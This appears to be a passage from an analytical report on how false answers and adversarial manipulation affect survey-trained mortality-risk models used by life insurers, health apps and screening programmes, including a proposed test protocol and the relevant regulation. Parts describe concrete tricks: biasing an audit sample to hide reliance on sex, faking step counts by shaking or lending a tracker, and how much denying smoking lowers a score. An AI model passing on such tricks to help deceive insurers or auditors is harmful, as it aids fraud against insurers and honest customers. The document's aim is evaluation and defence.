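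Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, turned this into an attack on audits. In their scenario, an auditor checks whether a company's model relies on a sensitive input, such as sex, using a sample of records that the company supplies. The company leaves the model unchanged but favours records that make the input look unimportant, while keeping the predictions in the sample close to those in the full data. In tests on four datasets about income, crime and bank marketing, the attack typically reduced the apparent importance of the sensitive input by about 90% on two datasets and by half on the other two. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect it.

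The attack works because the auditor lets the company choose the sample. An auditor could draw the comparison group independently if the model were trained on the public NHANES files.

Changing how the data represent an input can have a similar effect. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used data from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, to predict income and health insurance coverage. For one person predicted to have a low income, age was the most important input. When they grouped ages into 12 bands without changing the model, age dropped to fifth and the predicted category stayed the same. Merging two racial groups into one category could make race appear almost irrelevant. They also designed age bands to hide the importance of age, with little effect on the predictions. An auditor can guard against this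 by requiring explanations in terms of the values the model receives.

Even an accurate SHAP value doesn't measure how much a person could gain by lying. In the example, if 20% of the comparison group smoke, the average risk of 8% at the man's age implies a risk of 6.5% for non-smokers of that age. Denying that he smokes would lower his predicted risk by 7.5 points, almost twice the SHAP value of smoking. To measure that drop, a tester has to change the answer and run the model again.

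### A test protocol for a survey-trained model

A developer could run the following test on the public NHANES files. It covers the whole system, including any step that fills in missing answers, flags unusual records or rejects inconsistent ones.

Each input needs separate budgets for accidental errors and deliberate lies. In the table's examples, the figures for weight, blood pressure and glucose come from measured errors or normal variation, and the others are judgements.

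| Input | Accidental error | Deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | None | None |
| Smoking | None | Any valid answer |
| Physical activity | One level | Any level |
| Weight stated on a form | 1.4 kg | 10 kg |
| Systolic pressure | 20 mmHg, from the wrong cuff | 20 mmHg |
| Glucose | 5.0% | 5.8%, the average gain from submitting the best of five tests |
| Diagnoses | One left out | Any number left out |

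The program corrects derived values such as BMI and rejects any record that breaks a feasibility rule or the questionnaire's logic. Values should also stay within the range of the training data. Otherwise, a defence may score well for catching changes that a simple range check would catch.

**Attack the whole system.** An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If a(x′) is a detector's anomaly score and t is the level at which it raises an alarm, the attacker looks for the x′ that

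minimises f(x′), subject to a(x′) ≤ t and all the rules above

For categorical answers, the program can try every combination. Linear and fully monotone models have an exact solution, and integer programming may find one for trees. For other models, the tester should combine gradient and genetic searches with records built against substitute models, and keep extending the search until the results stop getting worse. If an attack does less damage with a larger budget than with a smaller one, it has failed and the tester needs a better attack.

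**Reporting results by subgroup.** Averages over all adults can look good because of age alone. The tester should therefore report results by age band, sex and ethnic group, and for people with and without serious illness, along with the number of deaths in each group, which may be too small for a precise estimate. Elnawawy and colleagues, for example, reported recall separately for patients their detector had not trained on, and found that it had risen from 0.65 to 0.71.

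A defence could make a model even less responsive to illness than the ones Pias and colleagues tested. To check for this, the tester should worsen several inputs together, as a real disease would, and confirm that the predicted risk rises by an amount doctors consider reasonable.

**Count the decisions that change.** If c is the threshold for a decision, the main result is the share of high-risk people who could get below it:

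(survey weight of people with f(x) ≥ c who can reach f(x′) < c) / (survey weight of all people with f(x) ≥ c)

The tester should compare how well the model identifies deaths with and without the defence, both when everyone answers honestly and when people lie. Suppose that of 100 people who will die within five years, the undefended model flags 50 if they all tell the truth and 30 if they all lie, while the defended model flags 44 and 38. If a share q of these people lie, and lying is unrelated to how easy they are to identify, the undefended model flags 50 − 20q and the defended one 44 − 6q. The defence therefore identifies more deaths only if more than about 43% of them lie. If they lied as rarely as nicotine users in NHANES (about 4%), the defended model would identify about five fewer deaths than the undefended one. If they lied as often as those hoping for a lung transplant (about 85%),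 it would identify about six more.

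## Life insurance

Life insurers have compared real applicants' answers with blood tests and medical records to measure how often the answers are false. Their figures describe whole underwriting programmes, of which a mortality-risk model may be only one part. Many of the figures come from reinsurers, which take on part of an insurer's risk for a fee. Some reinsurers also sell models and advice, so they have a commercial interest in making insurers worry about misreporting.

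### From application to price

In full underwriting, a nurse measures the applicant's height, weight and blood pressure, and a laboratory tests blood and urine. The insurer then assigns a risk class, such as preferred non-smoker, standard non-smoker or smoker, and the class largely determines the premium. Accelerated underwriting waives the examination and fluid tests for applicants who look like good risks. Klein and Li (2023), in *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report*, surveyed 24 life insurers and seven reinsurers for the Society of Actuaries, a professional body. In a typical programme, an application goes through five steps:

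1. The insurer checks whether the applicant's age and the size of the policy qualify. The most common limits were ages 18 to 60 and $100,000 to $1 million.
2. The applicant answers health questions online, on paper or by telephone.
3. The insurer looks up outside records. To decide whether to waive the tests, 88% of insurers used prescription histories, and the same share used MIB, a database through which insurers share information from earlier applications. Driving records were almost as common, and 11 of the 24 used credit data.
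4. An algorithm decides whether to waive the tests and which risk class the applicant belongs in. Half of the insurers used a single algorithm for both decisions.
5. The applicant gets an offer at the premium for that class, or the insurer sends him for full underwriting.

The algorithm may be a set of rules, a predictive model or both. Some predictive models estimate something other than the risk of death, such as the chance that an applicant is hiding a smoking habit.

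Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) covered 30 insurers. On average, 59% of applications qualified for accelerated underwriting, up from 42% in 2021, though only 12% qualified for a decision without any human review. Accelerated decisions took nine business days on average, compared with 28 for full underwriting.

The first accelerated underwriting programmes, from around 2010, charged customers for the extra risk. They usually offered no preferred class, so healthy people could find cheaper cover elsewhere, according to Morant (2019), in *Thoughts on How an Actuarial Control Cycle can Apply to Accelerated Underwriting*. Insurers later began to offer preferred classes at the same premiums as full underwriting. This attracted healthier customers, but it also let applicants get the best price based on answers that nobody had checked.

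### Where survey data come in

A life insurer can use survey data to train a mortality model, to test a model it trained on other data, or to set premiums. Most of the public evidence on how insurers use survey data is about testing.

Klarity, a British health data company, has a model that calculates a mortality score from activity, sleep and heart-rate data, which a watch or phone can collect. The model's training data cover 12 years and more than six million life years (a life year is one person followed for one year), according to Actuarial Post's *Underwriting accuracy boosted by wearable health technology*. In *Reclassifying mortality risk*, Bahna-Nolan, Gramelspacher and colleagues (2025) tested the model for the consultancy WTW. Klarity had trained it mostly on UK data, and they applied it to NHANES participants to see whether it also worked for Americans.

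According to the score, 34% of people in the second-best non-smoker class and 16% of those in the standard class had mortality in line with the best class. It placed 6% of people in the best class and 13% of those in the second-best closer to the standard class. WTW and Klarity promote the model to insurers together, so both benefit from a favourable result.

An earlier study, *Activity Level as a Mortality Predictor in a Population Sample* (Stout and Rigatti, 2020), used NHANES to test whether activity level improves mortality prediction beyond laboratory results. It took participants from 1999–2014, excluded those whom insurers would normally refuse, and rated the rest with CRL SmartScore, a proprietary laboratory score. At the same laboratory score, people who reported minimal activity died at 1.38 times the rate of the most active. In a model with that hazard ratio, an inactive applicant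 who claimed to be very active would lower his predicted death rate by 28%.

Munich Re's *Next-gen data sources in life underwriting* describes a third study, which used UK Biobank instead of a national survey. The reinsurer worked with Klarity on data from 58,631 people who had worn a wrist accelerometer, of whom 837 died. Klarity trained its models on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%.

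| Model or score | Training data | Test data | Use in pricing reported by the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarity's score, tested by WTW | Mostly UK data | NHANES | None |
| CRL SmartScore | Proprietary | NHANES 1999–2014 | None |
| Klarity's models, assessed by Munich Re | 80% of a UK Biobank subset | The other 20% | None |

According to Munich Re, insurers in recent industry surveys were "assessing, but not yet ready to adopt" wearable data. None of the three studies names an insurer that sets premiums with a model trained on a national survey.

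The UK Biobank result is also less certain than it looks. A model using step counts and medical history predicted deaths better than one using laboratory tests and medical history. Munich Re divided the test group into five classes with equal expected deaths. Mortality in the healthiest class was 56.4% of the average with the step-count model and 75.6% with the laboratory model. If the test data contained a fifth of the deaths, these percentages correspond to only about 19 and 25 deaths.

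The laboratory model was also at a disadvantage, because Munich Re had already used laboratory tests and physical examinations to remove people in poor health and imitate a pool of insurable people. An accelerated programme would not have those results, so a step-count model would have to assess more people who are seriously ill.

### How insurers check the answers

An applicant who expects a blood test has less reason to deny that he smokes. Insurers call this the sentinel effect. It makes new accelerated programmes look safer than they are. Insurers often test these programmes by applying the new rules to old applications that went through full underwriting. As Morant points out, those applicants knew that tests were coming and probably answered more honestly than people who expect none.

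Insurers use two kinds of random check to find out how people answer under the new rules. In a random holdout, the insurer puts some applicants who qualified to skip the tests through full underwriting anyway. In a post-issue audit, it obtains a customer's medical records after the policy is in force and works out which class the customer should have been in.

Holdouts and audits each find things that the other misses. Holdouts are better at catching smokers, because insurance laboratories routinely test for cotinine and a doctor may not know that a patient smokes. Audits find more people whom the insurer should have refused, because a doctor's records can reveal a past illness that doesn't affect a current blood test.

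Most applicants never face either check. Klein and Li found that insurers held out an average of 4% of eligible applications in 2022 and audited 6%. At 4%, an applicant is unlikely to be tested, and one who is selected can withdraw and apply elsewhere. In the terms of strategic classification, the expected penalty for lying is close to zero. Monitoring of sales agents covers far more cases, an average of 42% of applications or policies in 2024 among the insurers in Gen Re's survey that could give a figure.

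Withdrawals also distort the results. Suppose an insurer selects 1,000 applicants for a holdout and 100 of them withdraw, which is close to the industry average. Among the 900 who take the test, 40 turn out to be hiding a smoking habit, a rate of 4.4%. If half of those who withdrew were also hiding one, the true rate among all 1,000 is 9%.

Small holdout samples can also miss misreporting. If 2% of applicants hide a smoking habit, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* recommends several hundred to a thousand holdouts a year, which a small insurer may struggle to reach.

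Some insurers instead test the applicants who seem most likely to be lying. This catches more false answers per test, but it can't show how common they are among all applicants.

### What applicants misreport

*Accelerated Underwriting* (2024), by Seeman and Herzog of Munich Re, combined random holdouts and audits of more than 33,000 people who applied to 30 US programmes between 2013 and 2023. In 81% of cases, the holdout or audit put the applicant in the same class as the accelerated decision. The data included more than 1,400 confirmed tobacco users, 40% of whom had not disclosed their tobacco use.

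That is about ten times the rate in NHANES. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of money, because a programme may send people who admit to smoking for full underwriting, which removes honest smokers from the audited group. Tobacco users made up only about 4% of the people Seeman and Herzog studied. Hidden users were about 1.7% of everyone checked, compared with 1.2% in NHANES. But audits of medical records miss many smokers, so the true share among applicants is higher than 1.7%.

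The evidence that tobacco misreporting is growing is also mixed. The overall rate rose over the years, but new programmes kept joining the data. Among programmes with several years of results, about as many had a falling rate as a rising one.

Applicants also understate their weight. Munich Re's undated article *Predictive Analytics and BMI Misrepresentation* counts a BMI as misreported if the applicant understates it by at least 6%. For a man who weighs 95 kg and gives his true height, that means claiming to weigh 89.3 kg or less. In about six years of applications, 20% of applicants misreported their BMI. The article gives no sample size. All of these applicants went through full underwriting, where someone would measure them, so the rate may be higher when nobody does.

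Munich Re estimated that accepting all of these applicants without an examination would raise mortality by 2.2%. It also built a model to predict which applicants were understating their BMI. Examining the fifth most likely to be doing so would reduce the extra mortality to 1.4%. This is a 36% reduction, though Munich Re describes it as nearly half. The company offers such models to insurers.

Stated BMI was little help in finding false answers, because people misreported at roughly the same rate whether they claimed to be slim or heavy. According to the article, the main predictors of misreporting are largely demographic and geographic, such as age, sex, wealth and county, so a model of this kind bases its estimate of an applicant's honesty partly on where the applicant lives.

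### Estimating mortality slippage

Insurers express the cost of wrong classes as mortality slippage, the extra deaths they should expect because accelerated underwriting put people in better classes than full underwriting would have. If each person i has a relative mortality of Tᵢ in the class from full underwriting and Aᵢ in the class from accelerated underwriting, then

slippage = (sum of Tᵢ) / (sum of Aᵢ) − 1

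Morant gives an invented example with 86 policies. Relative mortality is the death rate compared with a standard mortality table.

| Class under full underwriting | Relative mortality | Issued as preferred | Issued as standard | Issued as smoker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 1.25 | 6 | 26 | 0 |
| Smoker | 2.00 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Substandard | 2.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
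| Decline | 5.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The insurer issued 49 policies as preferred, 29 as standard and eight as smoker, so it expects mortality of 49 × 0.80 + 29 × 1.25 + 8 × 2.00 = 91.45. Expected mortality is 110.5 with the classes from full underwriting, so slippage is 110.5/91.45 − 1, or 20.8%.

Slippage would be 9.3% without the three people whom full underwriting would have declined, so the estimate depends heavily on the mortality that the insurer assumes for them. Slippage is 14% if the insurer assumes 3.00 instead of 5.00, and 31% if it assumes 8.00. Their actual mortality would vary by the reason for refusal. PartnerRe, another reinsurer, found a mortality of about 500% for applicants with a BMI of 50 or more.

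A second assumption concerns the mortality of people whom the new method rejects but full underwriting would have accepted. Hu and Pickett (2026), in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, describe two ways to treat them. Suppose full underwriting accepts 100 people with an average mortality of 1.00. The new method rejects three of them and accepts two others whose mortality is 5.00. If the three rejected people were ordinary risks, mortality among the 99 accepted is (97 + 10)/99, or 1.08, which is slippage of 8%. If they were rejected because of a real danger and their mortality was also 5.00, the other 97 must be healthier than average, and the result is (85 + 10)/99, or 0.96, which is an improvement of 4%.

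The published estimates vary widely.

| Source | Basis | Estimated slippage |
|---|---|---|
| Seeman and Herzog | Random holdouts, 16 programmes | 12% |
| Seeman and Herzog | Post-issue audits, 18 programmes | 15% |
| Klein and Li | Random holdouts, 15 insurers, 2022 | 17% (range −4% to 70%) |
| Klein and Li | Post-issue audits, 6 insurers, 2022 | 9% (range 0% to 15%) |
| Klein and Li | Comparison with full underwriting, 20 insurers, 2022 | 9% (range below −10% to above 25%) |
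| Gen Re | Insurers' own estimates, 26 insurers, 2025 | 6% to 15% at 66% of insurers |

Seeman and Herzog summarise their results as 10% to 15% for an average programme. Klein and Li work for the consultancy Milliman, and their survey is more independent of the reinsurers, but it relies on what insurers chose to report. Unlike Seeman and Herzog, they found a higher figure with holdouts than with audits. Only six insurers reported audit results, so the difference may be chance.

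Slippage seems to be rising. Seeman and Herzog found that it increased in more programmes than it decreased in, and Gen Re reported an upward trend in data from 11 insurers in 2024. Gen Re also found slippage 80% higher among men than women, compared with a little over 25% higher in Seeman and Herzog's data.

These figures are estimates, not counts of actual deaths. Accelerated policies are fairly new and their holders are mostly young and healthy, so few have died. A study of claims could show which estimates are right, but *Insights from Recent and Upcoming SOA Experience Studies*, by Wurzburger, Holland and Shaughnessy, lists no separate mortality study of accelerated underwriting among the plans for 2026 and beyond.

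Slippage also reflects honest mistakes as well as lies. A man may honestly say that he has never had high cholesterol when a blood test would reveal it and put him in a worse class. About 70% of the unfavourable results in US holdouts were standard risks who had received preferred rates, according to Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting and mortality slippage in the Canadian life insurance market*. Canadian insurers typically offer only a smoker and a non-smoker class in accelerated underwriting programmes, which removes this kind of error. Without a preferred rate to reach, applicants also have less to gain from a small lie about weight.

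### Falsified step counts

A step counter records only movement, so its owner can lend it to a more active relative or fasten it to something that swings.

An applicant could gain a lot by faking steps. In Munich Re's UK Biobank data, people with fewer than 5,000 steps a day had more than four times the mortality of those with at least 15,000. Most of the benefit came from moving from below 5,000 to about 7,000. Smokers with at least 7,000 steps had lower mortality than non-smokers with fewer than 5,000. An applicant who takes 4,000 steps a day could reach 7,000 by shaking the tracker for half an hour at 100 steps a minute. If the insurer asked for a week of data, as the UK Biobank researchers did, he would need to shake it for three and a half hours.

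This shows that cheating is feasible, but not how often applicants would do it. UK Biobank participants had no reason to cheat, as Munich Re acknowledges. Neither the Munich Re study nor the WTW article reports a test with falsified readings. The tobacco and BMI figures suggest that some applicants would try, but they can't be used to estimate how many, since faking steps takes more effort than giving a false answer on a form.

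An applicant can also walk more for a week and then stop. The readings are genuine, but a model trained on people's normal habits would underestimate the applicant's risk. Munich Re advises insurers to make sure the data reflect a lasting habit. Requiring a year of past readings would make both tricks harder, but it would exclude people who have just bought a device.

An insurer could also check whether the wearer's pulse rises with the step count. This check would detect a watch attached to a swinging object, but not one worn by another person. It could also make honest people look suspicious, because the optical sensors in popular watches can be less accurate for people with darker skin or obesity.

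### Who bears the cost

The insurer pays for false answers first, through extra claims. *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old man who buys a 20-year policy with a $250,000 death benefit. If the insurer puts him in the best non-smoker class when he belongs in the standard one, the expected extra claims have a present value of $69. If the medical examination and tests would have cost more than that, the insurer still saves money by skipping them.

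Hu and Kocisak compare slippage to the cost of a sales promotion. In Gen Re's survey, 78% of approved applicants in accelerated programmes took the policy, compared with 63% after full underwriting. An insurer may therefore knowingly accept some manipulation in return for more sales.

Honest customers may pay for other applicants' false answers. In Morant's example, people who belong in the preferred class have a relative mortality of 0.80, but the average for everyone placed in it is 1.00. If the insurer prices the class to cover its claims, the part of the premium that pays for deaths rises by 25% for the 40 people who belong there. Gen Re found that about 80% of 24 insurers include the effect of such misclassification, called slippage, in their prices in some form.

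Applicants whom a model wrongly flags for misreporting lose time and have to undergo tests. Suppose that 20% of applicants misreport, and that an insurer examines the fifth whom a BMI model ranks as most suspect. If that group misreports at twice the average rate, 60% of the people examined have not misreported. Many will never find out why the insurer selected them. Of the 24 insurers in Klein and Li's survey, 20 recorded why an applicant did not qualify for the waiver of tests, and only ten of those gave the reason to the applicant or the agent.

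The policyholder's family can lose the most. All 24 insurers said they would cancel an accelerated policy for material misrepresentation, meaning a false answer that mattered to the decision, and 20 would do so for a material omission. In most US states, an insurer has two years from issue to contest a policy on these grounds. If a man who denied smoking dies in the second year, his widow may have to fight for the payout, even if the agent filled in the form. Cancellations may be rare in practice, since one insurer commented that it cancels perhaps one policy every few years.

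An insurer controls the model and the class boundaries, so it can change an applicant's price even when nothing about the applicant has changed. Hu and Pickett note that stricter boundaries reduce measured slippage but leave actual mortality the same. In Morant's example, the insurer could move ten of the 40 people who belong in the preferred class to the standard class. Expected mortality would rise from 91.45 to 95.95 and slippage would fall from 20.8% to 15.2%, with no change in anyone's health. The ten healthy people would pay 56% more for the part of the premium that covers deaths. This may be a legitimate way to cover losses, but an applicant who sees only the final price can't tell whether the insurer changed its rules or judged his health to be worse.

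### What the law requires

Under the EU AI Act, AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance are high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

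Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not prescribe a particular test. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which would not include a mortality-risk model. Whether Article 15 covers lies by applicants is also debatable, because it refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses, and the insurer has invited the applicant to fill in the form. A developer would still find it hard to show that a pricing model is robust without testing it on false answers, the most obvious threat to it.

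In the United States, states regulate insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023 that each state can choose to issue as guidance. It calls for insurers to have a written programme for managing AI and lists robustness among the qualities to assess, but does not require adversarial testing. The NAIC (2025) also asks life insurers on its reporting form for 2026 whether they used accelerated underwriting, which will at least give regulators a count of the companies that do.

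Colorado's rules are stricter. A 2021 law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. A regulation for life insurers, in force since November 2023, requires them to document how they govern such models, test them for unfair discrimination and monitor them for drift. The rules cover data from connected consumer devices, so an insurer that used step counts would have to comply. A model that predicts misreporting from wealth and county would probably need the same checks. But neither the law nor the regulation requires insurers to find out how far a false answer can lower the price.

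## Clinical use

In medicine, a risk score that is too low or too high can harm someone, whereas a life insurer mainly worries about predictions that are too low. A patient whose score is too low may miss a check-up they need, while one whose score is too high may have pointless tests or take a place that a sicker patient should have had.

### Scores in use and scores proposed

At least one company already offers consumers a survey-trained score. Elfie, which makes a health app, has a "biological age" model. Two of its employees, Toh and Legourd, in *Development and Validation of an Accessible Tiered Biological Age Model*, describe two Cox models that they fitted to NHANES participants and their linked death records. They convert each person's risk into years:

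biological age = age + (b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ) / b_age

Here x₁ to xₖ are all the inputs except age, and b_age is the coefficient for one year of age.

The simpler model uses only age, sex, smoking, sleep, physical activity and history of heart disease. In a later NHANES sample it had a C-index of 0.858, compared with 0.870 for the full model, which adds blood tests and other measurements. A user can falsify most of the simpler model's inputs by giving a different answer. Its smoking score runs from −1 for someone who has never smoked to 1.5 for someone who smokes at least 20 cigarettes a day. If the published hazard ratios of 1.51 for smoking and 1.11 for age apply to one point and one year, a pack-a-day smoker who claims never to have smoked lowers his biological age by

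2.5 × ln(1.51) / ln(1.11) = 9.9 years

Few people have a reason to deceive a wellness app, but the score can mislead honest users. On average, the simpler model puts American adults 3.0 years below their actual age, while the full model puts them 4.1 years above it. These averages come from different samples, because the full model required complete laboratory data, but a user who adds blood results might still see their score rise by several years with no change in health.

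Toh and Legourd explain that the app also uses sleep stages, heart-rate variability and whether people take their medicines, none of which they could validate with NHANES. The C-indexes therefore don't measure how well the complete score performs. The evidence comes from the company that makes the app. The article also gives two different death counts for the simpler model, 2,164 and 6,844.

Other uses are still proposals. In community screening, everyone who attends would answer the questions and get a score. Lin and colleagues present their work as a step toward such screening. A health service could instead score the records it already holds and invite the people at highest risk for preventive care. A 2025 preprint, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Mortality Risk Detection in National Health Data*, suggests that models like its own could guide "targeted outreach". People who aren't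 invited may never learn that they had a score, so they can't correct a mistake in it.

A low risk score does harm only if it changes what someone does. It does no harm to a woman with chest pain who sees her doctor anyway, but if she cancels the appointment because of it, she may lose months of treatment. A high score can lead to blood tests, scans and weeks of worry for a person who would have been fine.

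Even a correct score can be a poor guide to whom to invite for a check-up, because a high risk of death doesn't mean that the check-up will help. An 88-year-old man may have the highest score on the list but benefit much less than a 50-year-old smoker with a much lower score.

### Errors among 10,000 people

The 2025 preprint used data on 4,188 adults from the 2011–2012 NHANES cycle, with deaths up to 2019. Its best model was an XGBoost model that gave extra weight to deaths in training. It had a recall of 30.7% and an F1-score of 35.4%. The F1-score combines precision P and recall R:

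F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for precision gives

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.354 × 0.307 / (0.614 − 0.354) = 0.418

About 42% of the people the model flagged had died by the end of follow-up. The table applies these figures to 10,000 adults, assuming 8% die over a similar period.

| | Die | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 246 | 342 | 588 |
| Not flagged | 554 | 8,858 | 9,412 |
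| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The model makes 896 mistakes. Predicting survival for everyone would make only 800, but it would identify nobody to invite. Of the people the model flags, 42% die, compared with 5.9% of the rest, so it could help a health service decide whom to call first. It would be a poor basis for reassuring people it doesn't flag, because they include more than two-thirds of those who die.

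Precision falls when deaths are rarer, so the table applies only where the death rate is close to that in the preprint's sample. According to the preprint, deaths make up under 10% of records in such data. In the preprint, the share of deaths also differed significantly between the raw data and the analysed records (χ² = 48.26), so the people left after data preparation may not represent the whole survey.

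### Thresholds, doctors and repeat tests

A health service can identify more of the people who will die by lowering the threshold. For every 100 deaths, the lower threshold that Lin and colleagues tried with their full model identifies 31 more people and raises about 80 more false alarms, or 2.6 for each additional person identified. That is a small burden if a flag leads to a phone call, but the higher threshold may be better if a flag leads to an invasive test.

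A doctor who reviews the flagged patients can remove some false alarms. Suppose she dismisses 60% of them but also dismisses 10% of the flagged patients who will die. False alarms in the example fall from 342 to 137, and missed deaths rise from 554 to 579. Her review can't help the 554 people whom the model missed, because she never sees their files.

A doctor may also rely too heavily on the score. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls this automation bias in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The doctor may act on a wrong alert, or fail to act because no alert appeared. The FDA warns that the bias is stronger in urgent situations, when the doctor has little time to consider anything else. Doctors have more time to check a score before inviting a patient to preventive care than to check an alarm in intensive care.

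Repeating a measurement helps with random errors, but the effect depends on which patients the clinic remeasures. Suppose a programme flags systolic pressures above 140 mmHg, and single readings vary around a person's true average with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. A single reading has a 31% chance of falsely flagging a man whose average is 136 and the same chance of missing a man whose average is 144.

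If the clinic repeats only high readings and counts a patient's blood pressure as high only when both readings are high, the first man's risk of a false alarm falls to 10%, but the second man's risk of being missed rises to 52%. Averaging four readings for everyone cuts both risks to 16%. A second reading doesn't help if the cuff is the wrong size both times, and a smoker who denies smoking will probably deny it again if asked. In either case, the clinic needs another source of information, such as a cotinine test for smoking.

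### When manipulation outnumbers ordinary error

Some people in the example programme may understate their risk, perhaps because they fear that an employer will see the result. Others may exaggerate it to get a free check-up. The next table assumes that every attempt to manipulate the result succeeds and that the people who try are otherwise typical.

| Share of people who alter their answers | Extra missed deaths if they understate risk | Extra false alarms if they exaggerate risk |
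|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 177 |
| 4% | 10 | 354 |
| 10% | 25 | 886 |
| Ordinary errors, for comparison | 554 | 342 |

Understating risk can never cause most of the missed deaths here. Even if all 10,000 people did it, they would hide only the 246 deaths that the model would otherwise have found. In general, manipulation causes more missed deaths than ordinary error only if the share of people who understate their risk is greater than

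(1 − R) / R

where R is the model's recall. With a recall of 68% this share is 47%, and with a recall of 90% it is 11%. The better a model is at finding deaths, the more of its remaining failures could come from false answers.

Exaggeration overtakes ordinary error at a much lower rate of manipulation. The model leaves 8,858 survivors unflagged, so manipulated false alarms outnumber the 342 ordinary ones once 3.9% of people exaggerate successfully. If only half of the attempts succeed, 7.7% of people would have to try.

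Those false alarms can also displace other patients. Suppose the clinic has 588 places, enough for everyone the model would flag if people answered honestly. If 2% of the people it wouldn't have flagged exaggerate their risk, another 188 join the list, of whom about 11 will die during the period. If the clinic fills its places by lottery, about 60 of the 246 people the model had correctly identified lose their places. If it takes the highest scores first, exaggerators with high scores may displace even more of them.

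These rates are assumptions, because no one has measured them in a screening programme of this kind. Perhaps not even a few percent of patients would bother to exaggerate. A clinic or insurer that prepares the records could alter that share much more easily, particularly if its income depended on the records.

### Whether payment makes attacks likely

The best-known argument that this will happen comes from Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*. It concerns medical models in general, mainly those that US health insurers use to approve or reject claims, and it has four steps:

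1. Claims decisions direct trillions of dollars. Doctors and hospitals want to maximise payments, and insurers want to minimise them.
2. Insurers increasingly use machine learning to check the claims.
3. Researchers have found adversarial examples for essentially every type of model they have studied.
4. Healthcare providers already shape their records to influence decisions, so some of them will adopt more powerful methods when these become useful.

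For the third step, Finlayson and colleagues point to their own successful attacks on three medical image classifiers. In one example, a model was more than 99% confident that a mole was benign. After the researchers changed each pixel very slightly, the model was 100% confident that the mole was malignant.

The fourth step is based on billing practice. Some providers upcode services as well as diagnoses, but other tactics involve no false statement. Finlayson and colleagues describe advice on the Endocrine Society's website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers are likely to reject that combination. The website advises doctors to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as hypertension. An algorithm could search for such combinations.

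A doctor might manipulate a risk model to help a patient rather than out of greed. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid painkiller, but the patient's insurer uses a risk model to block prescriptions. The doctor might add a phrase or code to the record that she knows will get the prescription approved.

Later evidence supports the part of the argument about incentives. The projected cost of upcoding in Medicare Advantage shows how much organisations will inflate diagnoses when their payments depend on recorded illness. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, cites a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 doctors and other medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses.

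Neither example shows anyone searching for an input that would fool a machine-learning model. An organisation that knows a payment formula can record the diagnoses that pay most without such a search. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in healthcare. The billing figures can't show whether anyone has since attacked a deployed clinical model, because a successful attack might look like an ordinary claim.

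An obvious objection to Finlayson and colleagues is that easier frauds exist. A clinic that wants to be paid for removing a harmless mole can submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma instead of calculating changes to pixels. Finlayson similarly told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that there were far more effective ways to kill a person than manipulating a cancer diagnosis. He was more worried about billing, and called existing billing games "proto-adversarial attacks".

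Finlayson and colleagues argue that sophisticated attacks appear only after simpler ones fail. For example, insurers may start checking that each photograph belongs to the right patient, which would stop fraudsters from submitting another patient's photograph. Fraudsters could then subtly alter a photograph of the right patient instead. If this argument is right, the absence of sophisticated attacks in 2019 is weak evidence about the future.

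Giving a false answer to a survey-trained mortality model is often both a simple fraud and an adversarial attack, so the argument that easier frauds are available has less force here. A patient can guess without software that denying he smokes will lower his score. Chang and colleagues note that patients may falsify the data they supply, either to avoid stigma or to move up a surgery waiting list. Research has paid little attention to models like these. Only 2% of the security research that Chang and colleagues surveyed dealt with predicting disease risk, compared with 41.1% on diagnosis from images.

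There is little financial incentive to attack a mortality-risk model that reports a biological age in an app, because payments don't depend on the result. The incentive would be greater if a health plan paid clinics more for patients with high mortality scores.

Billing can distort a mortality score even when nobody is trying to manipulate the score. A model that uses a patient's record will probably overstate the patient's risk if the clinic added diagnoses to increase its income, and may understate it if the clinic left out a true diagnosis to avoid a rejected claim.

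Finlayson and colleagues suggest that hospitals store a checksum of each image or test result when it is captured. Hospitals could then detect a laboratory value that somebody changed later, but not an answer about smoking that was false when the patient gave it.

### What US device guidance asks

The FDA's advice on data poisoning and evasion is still a draft, marked "not for implementation". The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers what manufacturers should submit when seeking to market a device that uses AI. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027. Even final FDA guidance is a recommendation, whereas the EU AI Act imposes duties.

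According to the law firm Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA's draft guidance treats both threats as cybersecurity matters. A patient's false answer fits the definition of evasion but doesn't involve breaking into anything, so a manufacturer could secure the software well and still overlook it.

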